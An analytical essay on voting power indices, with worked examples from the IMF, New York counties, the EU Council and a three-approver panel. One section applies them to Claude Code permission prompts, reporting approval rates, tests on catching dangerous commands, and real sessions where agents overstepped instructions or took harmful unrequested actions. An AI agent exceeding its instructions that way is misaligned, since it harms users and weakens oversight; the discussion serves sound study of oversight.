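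Leech's figures support Keynes. Moving from a simple majority to 85 percent raises American preventive power from 0.764 to 1 and reduces American initiative power from 0.764 to almost nothing. Leech concludes that the Fund should take all decisions by simple majority and that the United States would gain influence if it did. That conclusion depends on a judgement about how much each kind of power matters. A government that mainly wants to block certain Fund decisions loses very little under a rule that lets hardly anything pass. Leech accepts that some constitutions make decisions difficult on purpose, for example to protect minorities.

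Choosing weights to match the Banzhaf index under a high threshold can distort the weights. Leech calculates that the United States would need 67 percent of the votes to have 17.5 percent of the power on the Fund's Executive Board with an 85 percent threshold. De Raaij and colleagues observe that the same kind of distortion gave the Town of Victor its veto in Ontario County.

Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, keeps the votes fixed and varies the threshold. The Board of Governors now has 191 members. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, so it still has a veto because the other members together cannot reach 85 percent. Its Banzhaf index is 23.26 percent under a simple majority and 2.90 percent at the 85 percent threshold, where Japan, China and Germany have the same index to two decimal places.

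Petróczy calculated the index of every member at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent and compared it with the member's share of the votes. The two match best at 58 or 59 percent, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58 percent, the United States has 16.93 percent of the power, and no country's share of power is more than about 3 percent larger or smaller than its share of the votes. However, only 26 percent of combinations lead to approval at that threshold, compared with about half under a simple majority.

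Matching shares does not settle how much blocking power anyone should have. A threshold of 58 percent would end the American veto, but Leech's figures suggest that this might make only a modest practical difference in the coin-flip model. With the 1999 votes, the United States could stop 92 percent of approvals at a threshold of 55 percent and 98 percent at 60. It would no longer be certain of stopping a proposal that everyone else supports, and that certainty is probably what it values most.

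### Whether a measure must credit a veto

Some theorists regard a low score for a veto holder as evidence against the measure. They turn this intuition into postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable measure of power should satisfy, and check which measures fail them.

Felsenthal and Machover proposed one such condition in 1998, the *blocker's share postulate*. If the smallest winning coalition has m members, a veto holder should have at least 1/m of the total power. The Shapley-Shubik index always satisfies this, but the Banzhaf index does not. Suppose an action needs L's signature and the signature of either a director or all three of L's deputies. The smallest winning coalition is L and the director, so L should have at least half of the power. L has nine swings, the director seven and each deputy one, which gives L a Banzhaf index of 9/19, slightly less than half. The American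 veto satisfies the postulate despite its small share of the power. At least 18 of the 24 directors must agree to reach 85 percent of the votes on the Executive Board, so the minimum share is only 1/18, or 5.6 percent.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) argues that this condition concerns the price of a vote rather than power over the outcome. In its example, an outsider wants an action approved and knows the voting rule but not the members' opinions. The cheapest plan is to bribe the smallest winning coalition. That coalition must include the veto holder, so the veto holder's vote is worth at least an equal share of the bribe. On this view, the condition suits an index of how people divide a prize, but a measure of influence need not satisfy it.

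Abizadeh and Vetta replace it with a *minimum-power blocker postulate*, which compares a veto holder with a dictator instead of with the other members. If the smallest winning coalition has m members, each veto holder should have at least 1/m of a dictator's power. They reason that the members of that coalition can act together as a dictator, and that a veto holder should have at least an average share of this joint power. All the measures they test give a dictator a power of 1, so each member of a committee of five that must be unanimous should have at least 1/5. The Shapley-Shubik index gives exactly 1/5, but the Banzhaf measure gives 1/16 and falls short by a larger factor as the committee grows.

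Another of their conditions, the *subadditivity blocker postulate*, concerns members who merge into a bloc and always vote together. If one of them holds a veto, the bloc's power should not exceed the sum of its members' earlier powers. When the veto holder refuses, the action fails anyway, so a partner's votes add nothing. A weaker version applies only when everyone in the bloc has a veto, and the Banzhaf measure fails even that. Three people who must all sign have a power of 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, but if they merge, the bloc is a dictator with a power of 1.

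The Shapley-Shubik index satisfies the weaker version but not the stronger one, as the panel's own rule shows. L has 2/3 and D1 has 1/6, which add up to 5/6. If they merge, they can approve or refuse anything, so their power is 1. The extra 1/6 comes from D2, who is now a dummy. This case is not a counterexample for the Banzhaf measure, because L's 3/4 and D1's 1/4 already add up to 1.

The subadditivity test is a weaker objection than it seems, because it adds up members' powers. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding Banzhaf values, which are probabilities of events that can happen together. When three people must all sign and all three do, each could have reversed the result, so the sum counts that combination three times. The sum also leaves out combinations in which two people refuse, since neither could reverse the result alone. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a bloc's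 power to stay within the sum of its members' powers.

The Banzhaf measure meets the last condition, but the Shapley-Shubik index does not. Suppose the organisation adds a security officer to the panel and requires the officer's signature on every action, leaving the rest of the rule unchanged. The ratio of L's power to each deputy's should presumably stay the same. On the Banzhaf measure, L falls from 3/4 to 3/8 and each deputy from 1/4 to 1/8, so L still has three times a deputy's power. On the Shapley-Shubik index, L falls from 2/3 to 5/12 and each deputy from 1/6 to 1/12, so L goes from four times a deputy's power to five. Felsenthal and Machover took this as proof that the index does not measure influence. Abizadeh and Vetta keep the condition but apply it separately to the power of yes votes and the power of no votes.

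Coleman's measures make the officer's effect easier to see. The number of winning coalitions stays at three and nobody's swings change, so L and the deputies have the same preventive power, or ability to block an action, as before. The number of losing coalitions rises from five to thirteen, which reduces their initiative power, or ability to get an action approved. L's initiative power falls from 3/5 to 3/13.

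Abizadeh and Vetta's *recursive measure* satisfies all five of their postulates, counting the strong and weak versions separately. It gives partial credit to people who helped produce an outcome but could not have reversed it alone. If three of five people refuse under a unanimity rule, the Banzhaf measure gives none of them credit, while the recursive measure gives each a third of the credit. Each person's power, averaged over all combinations of votes, is 9/40, just above the required 1/5.

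Partial credit makes sense for judging responsibility. If three people refuse an action, it would be strange to conclude that none of them contributed to the refusal. Partial credit is harder to defend as a measure of what one person can change, because any one of the three could have signed and the action would still have failed. Abizadeh and Vetta also selected the postulates in the same paper that promotes the measure that passes them. They acknowledge that this measure fails the blocker's share postulate, which they reject for independent reasons. The tests therefore show that the Banzhaf measure doesn't reward a veto as such, not that its probabilities are wrong.

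Two numbers also meet the demand for credit more easily than one. Every veto holder has a preventive power of 1, the same as a dictator, and anyone who can approve alone has an initiative power of 1. Napel similarly regards debates over which index is better as mostly futile, because each index brings out a different aspect of a rule.

### Stopping needed actions and letting harmful ones through

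An organisation that fears one person will hold up needed actions should look at preventive power. L's preventive power on the panel is 1, and because an unanswered request counts as a refusal, L can stop all work by going on holiday. Under the 4-of-5 rule, everyone has a preventive power of 2/3, but nobody can hold up an action that the other four support. Only a person with a score of exactly 1 can do that, and this holds however the others tend to vote.

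Initiative power is more relevant if the fear is that a careless or corrupt approver will push a harmful action through. L could turn three of the panel's five refusals into approvals, while each deputy could turn only one. L still needs a deputy's help, because only someone with an initiative power of 1 can approve an action alone.

Preventive power also matters when an approver can let a harmful action through by failing to stop it. Suppose L and D2 overlook a danger that D1 notices. D1 can't stop the action by refusing to sign, because the other two signatures are enough. A veto would let D1 stop such mistakes, but it would also let D1 block useful work.

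Raising the number of signatures always increases preventive power and reduces initiative power, so no threshold is best against both dangers. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm, and this can differ between two actions that the same people control. Evacuating a building for a false alarm usually does less harm than staying inside during a fire, so it makes sense to let anyone raise the alarm. In Coleman's example of farmers beside a stream, any one of them can pollute the water alone, but stopping the pollution is likely to take a majority. To protect the stream, the farmers would need to reverse these rules, requiring broad agreement to pollute it and letting any one of them stop the pollution.

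## How often approvers say yes, and whether they decide independently

The Banzhaf measure and Coleman's measures treat each approver's vote as a fair coin flip. Abizadeh and Vetta separate this into two assumptions: each approver is as likely to say yes as no, and no approver's vote gives any clue to another's. Together they make every combination of votes equally likely. Either assumption can fail without the other. Three approvers may sign nearly everything yet decide independently, or sign half of what they see because they follow one another.

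### The case for coin flips

An organisation that writes an approval rule rarely knows which actions will come up or who will judge them. Felsenthal and Machover appeal to the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats all splits of the votes as equally likely when there are no grounds for expecting one more than another. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) gives a reason for treating yes and no alike, which is that rewording a proposal as its opposite swaps them. For example, a vote for building a road is a vote against leaving the land alone. Leech prefers to avoid any claim about ignorance and counts every combination because each member has the right to vote either way.

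The argument from rephrasing is weak for an approval panel, because nobody asks L, D1 and D2 to approve *not* deleting a file. People propose actions they expect to be acceptable, so a yes is probably much more common than a no. Leech's argument shows only that the rule permits every combination of votes, not that all combinations occur equally often.

### A test on elections

Critics object that no real body votes by coin flip. Results from large electorates can test this, because coin flips would produce extremely close elections. In a state with a million voters, the typical margin would be about 800 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The percentage margin would vary inversely with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with four times as many voters would have half the percentage margin.

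Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared each state's margin in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 with its number of voters. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. That power would be −0.5 if every voter flipped a coin, and 0 if the number of voters made no difference. The best fit was −0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so the coin-flip model predicts typical margins about a sixth as wide as Vermont's, while the fitted curve predicts margins slightly more than half as wide. In elections to state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national parliaments in Europe, every fitted power was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

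Gelman and colleagues attribute the gap to swings in opinion, since a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once. To test this in a simulation, they took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's results so that the country split evenly, and assigned the districts to states at random. This preserved the real differences between districts but removed anything neighbouring districts shared. The best-fitting power was then −0.494, almost exactly what coin flips imply. This is good evidence that the model fails on elections mainly because it ignores what voters have in common.

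The result undermines some of Banzhaf's conclusions. His two-stage method divides a representative's power by the square root of the population, so it finds that residents of large places have more power than residents of small ones when a county allocates power in proportion to population. Gelman and colleagues find that a voter's chance of breaking a tie is almost inversely proportional to the number of voters, falling roughly as its 0.9th power, and conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair. Under Nassau County's 1982 weights, a Hempstead resident had about five times the power of a Glen Cove resident by Banzhaf's method. Dividing by the 0.9th power of the population instead of the square root reduces that ratio to about 1.3.

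Defenders of the indices reply that a priori power is not meant as a forecast. *Voting in the European Union*, for example, says that the Banzhaf index concerns only potential voting power. Gelman and colleagues accept that rules should ignore passing political patterns, and they note that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are lopsided. But they think a general rule should be roughly right on average. They also point out that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, for instance by assuming that neighbours tend to agree.

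The reply works for statements about the rule alone. For example, North Hempstead was a dummy under the 1964 weights and L has a veto on the panel, however anyone votes. The reply is much less convincing when someone uses the indices to recommend how many votes a place should have, because that advice depends on how often real elections are close. The square-root rule doesn't apply to a three-person panel that nobody elects, but the panel's figures still depend on how often its members say yes and on what influences them all at once.

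### When most answers are yes

Suppose each of n equal approvers has the same approval propensity p and decides independently. Under a k-of-n rule, a member is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 people sign. For any particular group of k − 1 people, the probability that they all sign and the remaining n − k all refuse is pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose the group, so:

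probability of being pivotal = C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an approver's vote decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four people sign, and there are six ways to choose those two. Suppose each person signs independently with probability p. If p = 0.5, the probability that the approver's vote is decisive is 6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.375. If p = 0.97, it is 6 × 0.97² × 0.03², or about 0.005.

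| Signatures needed | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0016 | 0.0000008 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.0001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.154 | 0.005 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.110 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 | 0.410 | 0.885 |

The 3-of-5 rule gives each member the best chance of deciding if everyone flips coins, but only one chance in 200 if everyone approves 97 percent of proposals. Under the 5-of-5 rule, the same change raises each member's chance of deciding from 0.0625 to 0.885, because the other four now usually all approve. In general, a member of a k-of-n rule is pivotal most often when the approval probability p equals (k − 1)/(n − 1), since the other members then produce on average k − 1 signatures, one short of approval. That value is one half for 3-of-5 and three quarters for 4-of-5.

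The panel's results change just as much. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.97, L's probability of being pivotal, 1 − (1 − p)², rises from 0.75 to 0.999, while a deputy's, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.029. Under the same written rule, L goes from being pivotal three times as often as a deputy to 34 times as often.

The calculation does not use a member's own approval rate. L would be pivotal 99.9 percent of the time even if L signed everything unread. D1 could study every file and still be pivotal only about once in 34 proposals, because of how L and D2 vote. If D2 began refusing 30 percent of proposals while L still signed 97 percent, D1's probability of being pivotal would rise to 0.29.

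High propensities also affect the kind of power a member has. Under coin flips, L is pivotal equally often in approvals and refusals. With p = 0.97, approvals make up 97 percent of the cases in which L is pivotal, so L's power is almost entirely the power to block approval.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The 97 percent figure comes from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

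Users are much stricter when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, five approvers with a propensity of 0.61 would each be pivotal 34 percent of the time, close to the 37.5 percent in the coin-flip model. That model is therefore fairly accurate for plans, but it is wrong by a factor of about 70 for another kind of decision that Claude Code users make. An organisation that wants a realistic figure needs a propensity for each type of action as well as for each approver.

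A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic says most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 2 percent of actions were dangerous, an approver who refused all of those and approved 99 percent of the rest would still approve about 97 percent overall.

Anthropic paid for a study of how people treat dangerous commands, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so the approval propensity for dangerous commands rose from roughly 0.83 to 0.95.

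Anthropic published these results to support *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each command in place of the user. The company was making auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, though the comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Anthropic's earlier post was more cautious about auto mode. The classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and the company conceded that auto mode was arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In both posts, Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

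Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for different work.

The approval rate also leaves out decisions that never reach a person. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

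If each approver independently approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, as the average tester did, the panel would let through 85 percent of them. A 2-of-3 rule would let through 95 percent, more than one tester alone, because a single alert person could no longer stop a command. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the figure to 64 percent, and requiring five out of five would reduce it to 48 percent. If all five were as tired as the testers were late in a session, 77 percent would get through. Real approvers might do better because they know the system, or worse because each relies on the others to check.

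### Setting the propensity equal to the quota

A propensity other than one half can also matter when a body chooses its weights. De Raaij and colleagues' main case is the veto that the Town of Victor acquired on Ontario County's board. One of them came across it while calculating weights for the county.

The board has 21 members and needs different majorities for different decisions. Victor has 14.1 percent of the population, and the next-largest town, Farmington, has 12.6 percent. To give Victor 14.1 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, the county must give it 13.2 percent of the votes for a simple majority, 13.7 percent for three fifths and 14.9 percent for two thirds. For three quarters, Victor must get 26.5 percent of the votes, while Farmington gets 11.6 percent. Anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block a three-quarters majority, so Victor has a veto and Farmington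 does not. The power shares still match the population shares almost perfectly, so the index does not reveal this problem.

The cause is the same as for the low American index at the International Monetary Fund. If members vote by coin flip, the yes votes rarely reach a high quota and barely pass it when they do, so large members have little more power than small ones. Victor therefore needs a lot of extra weight to reach its target.

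De Raaij and colleagues propose replacing the coin flip with a probability of yes equal to the quota. For a three-quarters majority, each supervisor independently says yes with probability 3/4. They call the result the *adaptive Banzhaf index*. The number of yes votes then tends to be near the quota, where the decision is close, and they cite Banzhaf's remark that the test of a legislator's power comes when the others are closely divided.

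De Raaij and colleagues' main theorem concerns bodies that keep growing while each member's share of the votes shrinks towards zero. Under mild conditions, the ratio between two members' power on the adaptive index approaches the ratio between their weights, whatever the quota. This happens because, when the propensity equals the quota, a successful measure is almost equally likely to clear the quota by zero, one, two or three votes. A supporter with two votes can therefore overturn about twice as many of these results as a supporter with one. They also derive the limiting ratio for any other propensity, which settles a question about the ordinary index that had been open since 2004. Among indices that assume independent votes and treat members anonymously, only the adaptive one gives proportional power at every quota.

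A second theorem covers bodies with a few large members and very many tiny ones, such as a company where two big shareholders hold 20 and 30 percent of the votes and small shareholders hold the other 50 percent. If each small shareholder votes yes with probability 0.5, together they contribute almost exactly 25 percent. With a quota of 80 percent, the total reaches only 75 percent even if both big shareholders vote yes, so neither can decide anything and their combined share of the power approaches zero. If everyone instead votes yes with probability 0.8, the small shareholders contribute 40 percent, and the measure passes only if both big shareholders agree. The adaptive index is the only one of its kind under which large members keep some power at every quota, except at a few exact values where the calculation becomes unstable.

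The method works well on actual counties. For a three-quarters majority, the ordinary index gives the largest town more weight than its share of the population in all 16 New York counties that use weighted voting, and in seven of them the town gets a veto that its population does not justify. The adaptive index gives the largest town somewhat less than its share in every county and removes all seven unjustified vetoes. However, it leaves the largest town in Hamilton County not quite enough votes for a veto, though its population is just large enough to justify one. Hamilton has only nine towns, and the best weights under the adaptive index match power to population less closely there than those under the ordinary index, with a total discrepancy of 0.062 compared with 0.024.

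The new index can give the same panel different power shares, depending on which votes and quota are used to write its rule. One of the paper's own examples has the same winning coalitions as the panel. L holds half of the votes and each deputy a quarter. With a quota of 0.6, L is pivotal with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and each deputy with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so L has 7/11 of the power. With a quota of 0.7, the same people can approve the same actions, but L's share rises to 13/19. Someone could also write the rule as 98 votes for L, one for each deputy and a quota of 99, and L's share would then be 98 percent. De Raaij and colleagues reply that a county's quota is fixed by law and that the freedom to choose these numbers disappears as a body grows. That is reasonable for a board of 21 members, but a panel of three has no natural quota, so the adaptive index does not give it definite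 power shares.

The best-fitting weights can also produce undeserved vetoes. De Raaij and colleagues prove that for any quota above one half and any propensity, even one equal to the quota, there is a population distribution for which these weights give a veto to an arbitrarily small member. Their examples depend on finely balanced numbers, and they expect such cases to be rare in practice when the propensity is close to the quota.

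They also chose the propensity to say yes because it produces proportional weights. They did not measure how often Ontario's supervisors say yes, and there is no reason to think that supervisors say yes more often when the law requires a larger majority. The adaptive index is best understood as a tool for setting weights. It also assumes that voters decide independently, an assumption that Gelman and colleagues found at fault in elections.

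### Approvers who agree with one another

Suppose A, B and C decide under a 2-of-3 rule. Each says yes half of the time, but A and B always agree. Their two votes always settle the result, so C's chance of being pivotal is zero instead of 1/2, although the rule treats all three people alike. A is pivotal when B and C disagree, which still happens half of the time, so A's chance stays at 1/2, as does B's.

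Those figures mean different things depending on why A and B agree. If B copies A, B's vote changes whenever A's does, so A decides everything. If both rely on the same risk summary, the power lies with whoever writes it. A record of their votes would look the same in both cases.

Most approvers agree often but not always. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) describes a *common belief* model in which all members share a propensity p to vote yes, which varies from one proposal to the next. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a member is pivotal on a given proposal with probability 2p(1 − p). If p averages one half, the overall probability is 1/2 minus twice the variance of p. Fixing p at one half gives the Banzhaf value, 1/2, and Straffin's uniform p, with a variance of 1/12, gives the Shapley-Shubik value, 1/3. If p is always either 0 or 1, everyone always agrees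 and nobody is ever pivotal. Each member says yes half the time in all three cases, so you can't tell from an approval rate how much an individual vote matters.

Proposals themselves create this kind of agreement, because some are plainly harmless and others plainly bad. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' judgement had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6 percent of those 116, or about 16, but they stopped 6. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, compared with 90.5 percent if their judgements had been independent.

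Several methods build such links into a power index. In *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, Zwillinger (2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to members who are not equally likely to vote yes and to teams whose votes are correlated. He asks, for example, how much more united Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate.

The most established method is Guillermo Owen's, which *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) explains clearly. In 1977 Owen divided the members into *prior unions*, groups that tend to act together, and analysed two levels. At the first, the unions play against one another as single players. At the second, the members of each union compete over its power, and each subgroup's strength depends on what it could achieve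 with other whole unions if the rest of its own union stayed out. Owen first applied this method to the Shapley-Shubik index, and the version for the Banzhaf measure is called the *Banzhaf-Owen value*.

In the Banzhaf version, every other union flips one coin for all its members, while the colleagues of the person being measured flip their own. If A and B form a union under the 2-of-3 rule, C has a value of zero and A and B have 1/2 each, as in the direct calculation. If the two deputies on the panel form a union, L is pivotal only when their shared coin comes up yes, so L's value falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A deputy's value stays at 1/4. L loses power because the deputies no longer provide two separate chances of a second signature.

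Owen's method requires an analyst to decide in advance who belongs together, and it treats everyone in a union as equally close. It also excludes a deal between one member of a union and part of another union. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) instead allows for degrees of closeness by giving every coalition a *cohesion* score, which is higher when its members can more plausibly work together. In the Banzhaf version, each coalition containing a given member is weighted by its cohesion raised to a power b. The member's score is the share of this total weight that belongs to winning coalitions that would lose without them.

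In this example of the 2-of-3 rule, coalitions that combine C with anyone else have a cohesion of 1/4, and all others have a cohesion of 1. With b = 1, the coalitions that contain C have a total weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 7/4. C is decisive in the two pairs, which have a combined weight of 1/2, so C's score is 2/7 instead of 1/2. A and B stay at 1/2. With b = 2, C's score falls to about 0.11. The score therefore depends heavily on the exponent b. Pitz and Ferraz treat 1 as the natural choice, but their axioms do not determine it.

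Pitz and Ferraz's main example is the German Bundestag elected in February 2025. On the ordinary Shapley-Shubik index, the far-right AfD, with 152 seats, and the Social Democrats, with 120, have the same power, 0.233. But the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD. When they set the cohesion of every coalition between the AfD and another party to zero, the AfD's index falls to zero and the Social Democrats' rises to about 0.30. The adjusted index gives a more believable picture of who can form a government, but it is less informative about votes on individual bills, where the AfD's members can still vote with other parties uninvited.

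The same distinction matters on an approval panel. Cohesion measures how feasible it is for people to form an alliance, but approvers who judge actions separately never need one, so their past votes are more direct evidence of whether they decide independently. If D1 and D2 each refuse 3 percent of proposals independently, they will both refuse the same proposal about once in 1,000, while deputies who always agree will do so about 30 times. A count close to 30 would show that the deputies are far from independent. It would not show whether one copies the other, which an organisation would want to discourage, or both have learned to recognise the same dangerous actions, which it would want to encourage.

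## Proposals, bargaining and tests against real outcomes

A power index takes the proposal as given and measures how often one approver's yes or no changes the result. Before the vote, someone has to decide what to propose and which alternatives to leave out, and that choice can affect the outcome more than any of the votes.

### How a proposer exploits the rule

Suppose the panel of L, D1 and D2 approves a project's budget, which is now 20,000 dollars a year. Only the project's manager, who wants 70,000, can submit a request. The panel can accept or refuse the request but cannot change it. Each approver has a preferred budget and signs if the request is at least as close to that preference as the current budget is.

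| Approver | Preferred budget | Largest request they would sign |
|---|---|---|
| L | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| D1 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| D2 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The manager knows these preferences and asks for 60,000. That is 20,000 above what L prefers, and the current budget is 20,000 below it, so L is only just willing to accept. D2 signs gladly, and D1's refusal doesn't change the outcome. The manager gets four fifths of the increase they wanted. If L could amend the request, L would change it to 40,000, which both deputies also prefer to the current budget.

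Each approver's Banzhaf measure is the same whether the panel ends up with 60,000 or 40,000, because the same people can approve together either way. Political scientists call the manager's advantage *agenda power*, and it grows when refusal has worse consequences. If the project would get nothing without the panel's approval, L would sign anything up to 80,000, and the manager could ask for 70,000. If the project already had 45,000, L would refuse any increase, so controlling the request would not help the manager.

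A new approval rule can lower an approver's index while moving the outcome closer to what that approver prefers. If all three people must sign, the manager can ask for only 50,000, the most D1 will accept. L's Banzhaf measure then falls from 3/4 to 1/4, but the budget moves closer to the 40,000 that L prefers.

### The dispute over the European Union

Agenda power is central to the best-known attack on power indices, Garrett and Tsebelis's *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). Their other main premise is that EU decisions depend on what the governments and institutions want, which the indices either ignore or include in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They argue that analysts should count only coalitions whose members hold neighbouring positions, because if two governments support a proposal, a government whose views lie between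 theirs should support it too.

The other premise is that decisions depend on who may propose and who may amend. EU reforms have moved these rights between institutions, but moving them does not change the number of winning coalitions in the Council. Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that no index, however sophisticated, can capture the effect of these rights.

Defenders of the indices replied that nobody knows future preferences when designing an institution, so it makes sense to treat all possibilities as equally likely. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis objected that the results then depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. The panel has the same problem. L's Banzhaf measure is 3/4 and its Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3 only because the two divide up the deputies' possible votes differently, and either division could be said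 to reflect complete ignorance of how the deputies will vote.

Felsenthal and Machover answered that the critics had confused a priori power with *actual* power, which also depends on preferences and alliances. They argued that a constitution should not favour today's alliances, because governments and issues change. Britain and Spain might disagree about fishing and agree on something else, so a single left-to-right scale fits the Council badly. Felsenthal and Machover consider actual power equally worth studying, but want to measure it by adding information to the a priori model, which would serve as a benchmark.

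Felsenthal and Machover also found mistakes in the critics' argument. Garrett and Tsebelis had asked why four Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc, when their separate Banzhaf indices added up to about 0.32 and a bloc would have only 0.247. But these figures are shares of total power. Before rescaling, the separate measures add up to 0.325 and the bloc's is 0.355, though Felsenthal and Machover doubt that such a sum means much. They also noticed that the rule about neighbouring positions applied only to the governments voting yes. If members vote on the merits of a proposal, the same rule should apply to those voting no.

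Their answer on procedure is less convincing. They point out that analysts can combine several voting rules into one larger rule, with the Commission and the Parliament as additional voters. The larger rule captures an institution's power to refuse but not its power to choose what the others vote on. If the manager were added to the panel as a fourth person who must agree, the manager would have the same Banzhaf measure as L, 3/8, but that measure would not show whether the request was for 40,000 or 60,000. Garrett and Tsebelis are right that the standard indices miss agenda power, and that omission undermines any forecast of whose wishes will prevail.

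### Measures that include preferences and procedure

Three other participants in the 1999 debate, Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, proposed a *strategic measure* of power. It places the members' preferred policies, the proposal and the status quo in a space of possible policies, and works out the result of the procedure for many random arrangements. A powerful member should end up closer to their preferred policy, on average, than a dummy does:

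strategic power = (dummy's average distance − member's average distance) ÷ dummy's average distance

Suppose there are only two possible policies, one unit apart, and each person is equally likely to prefer either. A dummy gets the policy they prefer half the time, so their average distance from the outcome is 1/2. L gets the policy they prefer with probability 7/8, so their average distance is 1/8. L's strategic power is therefore (1/2 − 1/8) ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, which equals L's Banzhaf measure.

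Felsenthal and Machover prove that strategic power equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant if the space is perfectly symmetric and all preferences and proposals are random and independent. With three equally distant policies, for example, the constant is 1/2, so L has a strategic power of 3/8 and each deputy has 1/8. They regard this result as support for the Banzhaf measure. However, the proof assumes that proposals are random, so it does not cover a proposer who chooses them with the approvers in mind. The general measure can include such a proposer, but its values then depend heavily on the chosen space and probabilities, which they admit are difficult to choose.

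Varela and Prado-Dominguez (2012), in *Negotiating the Lisbon Treaty*, applied the strategic measure to two puzzles about the Council's present voting rule. The first is why small and medium-sized states agreed to the rule, which needed every government's consent, when it gave them a lower Shapley-Shubik index than the Treaty of Nice had. The second is why governments rejected an earlier draft, with thresholds of 50 percent of the states and 60 percent of the population, when every state's Banzhaf measure was higher under that draft. In the simulation, states take turns making take-it-or-leave-it proposals, and their preferences fall at random on 27 evenly spaced points. Varela and Prado-Dominguez conclude that the strategic measure largely resolves both puzzles. This is weak evidence, because it explains a single negotiation after the event. A simpler explanation for the second puzzle is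 that governments wanted the greater blocking power that higher thresholds gave them.

A measure based on distance can also overstate a member's power, because a member with moderate views may often be close to the result by luck, without affecting it. In *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, Napel and Widgrén (2011) instead ask whether a small change in a member's preferred policy would change the result. In the budget example, raising L's preferred budget from 40,000 to 41,000 lets the manager ask for 62,000, so L has influence. The same small change in D1's or D2's preference has no effect. If refusal would leave the project with nothing, the manager gets 70,000 either way and L has no influence, despite being pivotal in the vote. A member's strategic power is the probability that the result responds to their preference, averaged over random preferences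 and starting points.

Napel and Widgrén calculated this for the EU's *consultation procedure*, which is now less common. The Commission makes a proposal, and the Council can accept it by a qualified majority but can amend it only if all governments agree. They simulated a billion random cases for the Nice and Lisbon voting rules, assuming either that the Commission's preferences were independent of the governments' or that it wanted whatever the middle government wanted.

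The governments' shares of strategic power were often close to their Shapley-Shubik indices. With an independent Commission and the Lisbon rule, the difference was under 1 percent for every state. But when the Commission shared the middle government's view, Malta's share was 63 percent below its index and Germany's was 14 percent above. Under the Lisbon rule, a small state is usually pivotal when it completes the required number of states, which tends to put its views near the centre. A centrist Commission can then often get exactly what it wants, so the small state's vote has no effect on the content of the law.

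The standard measures did much worse on total influence. Every state's Banzhaf measure is higher under the easier Lisbon rule than under the Nice rule, with Germany's rising from 0.03 to 0.20, but the strategic model gives a different result.

| Whose preference affects the result | Independent Commission, Nice | Independent Commission, Lisbon | Centrist Commission, Nice | Centrist Commission, Lisbon |
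|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government's | 30% | 29% | 35% | 25% |
| The Commission's | 17% | 27% | 20% | 46% |

In the remaining cases, the status quo survives. The easier threshold helped the Commission rather than the governments, because the Commission had to make fewer concessions to get its proposals through. The manager in the budget example would benefit in the same way if one signature were enough, since D2 alone would approve the full 70,000.

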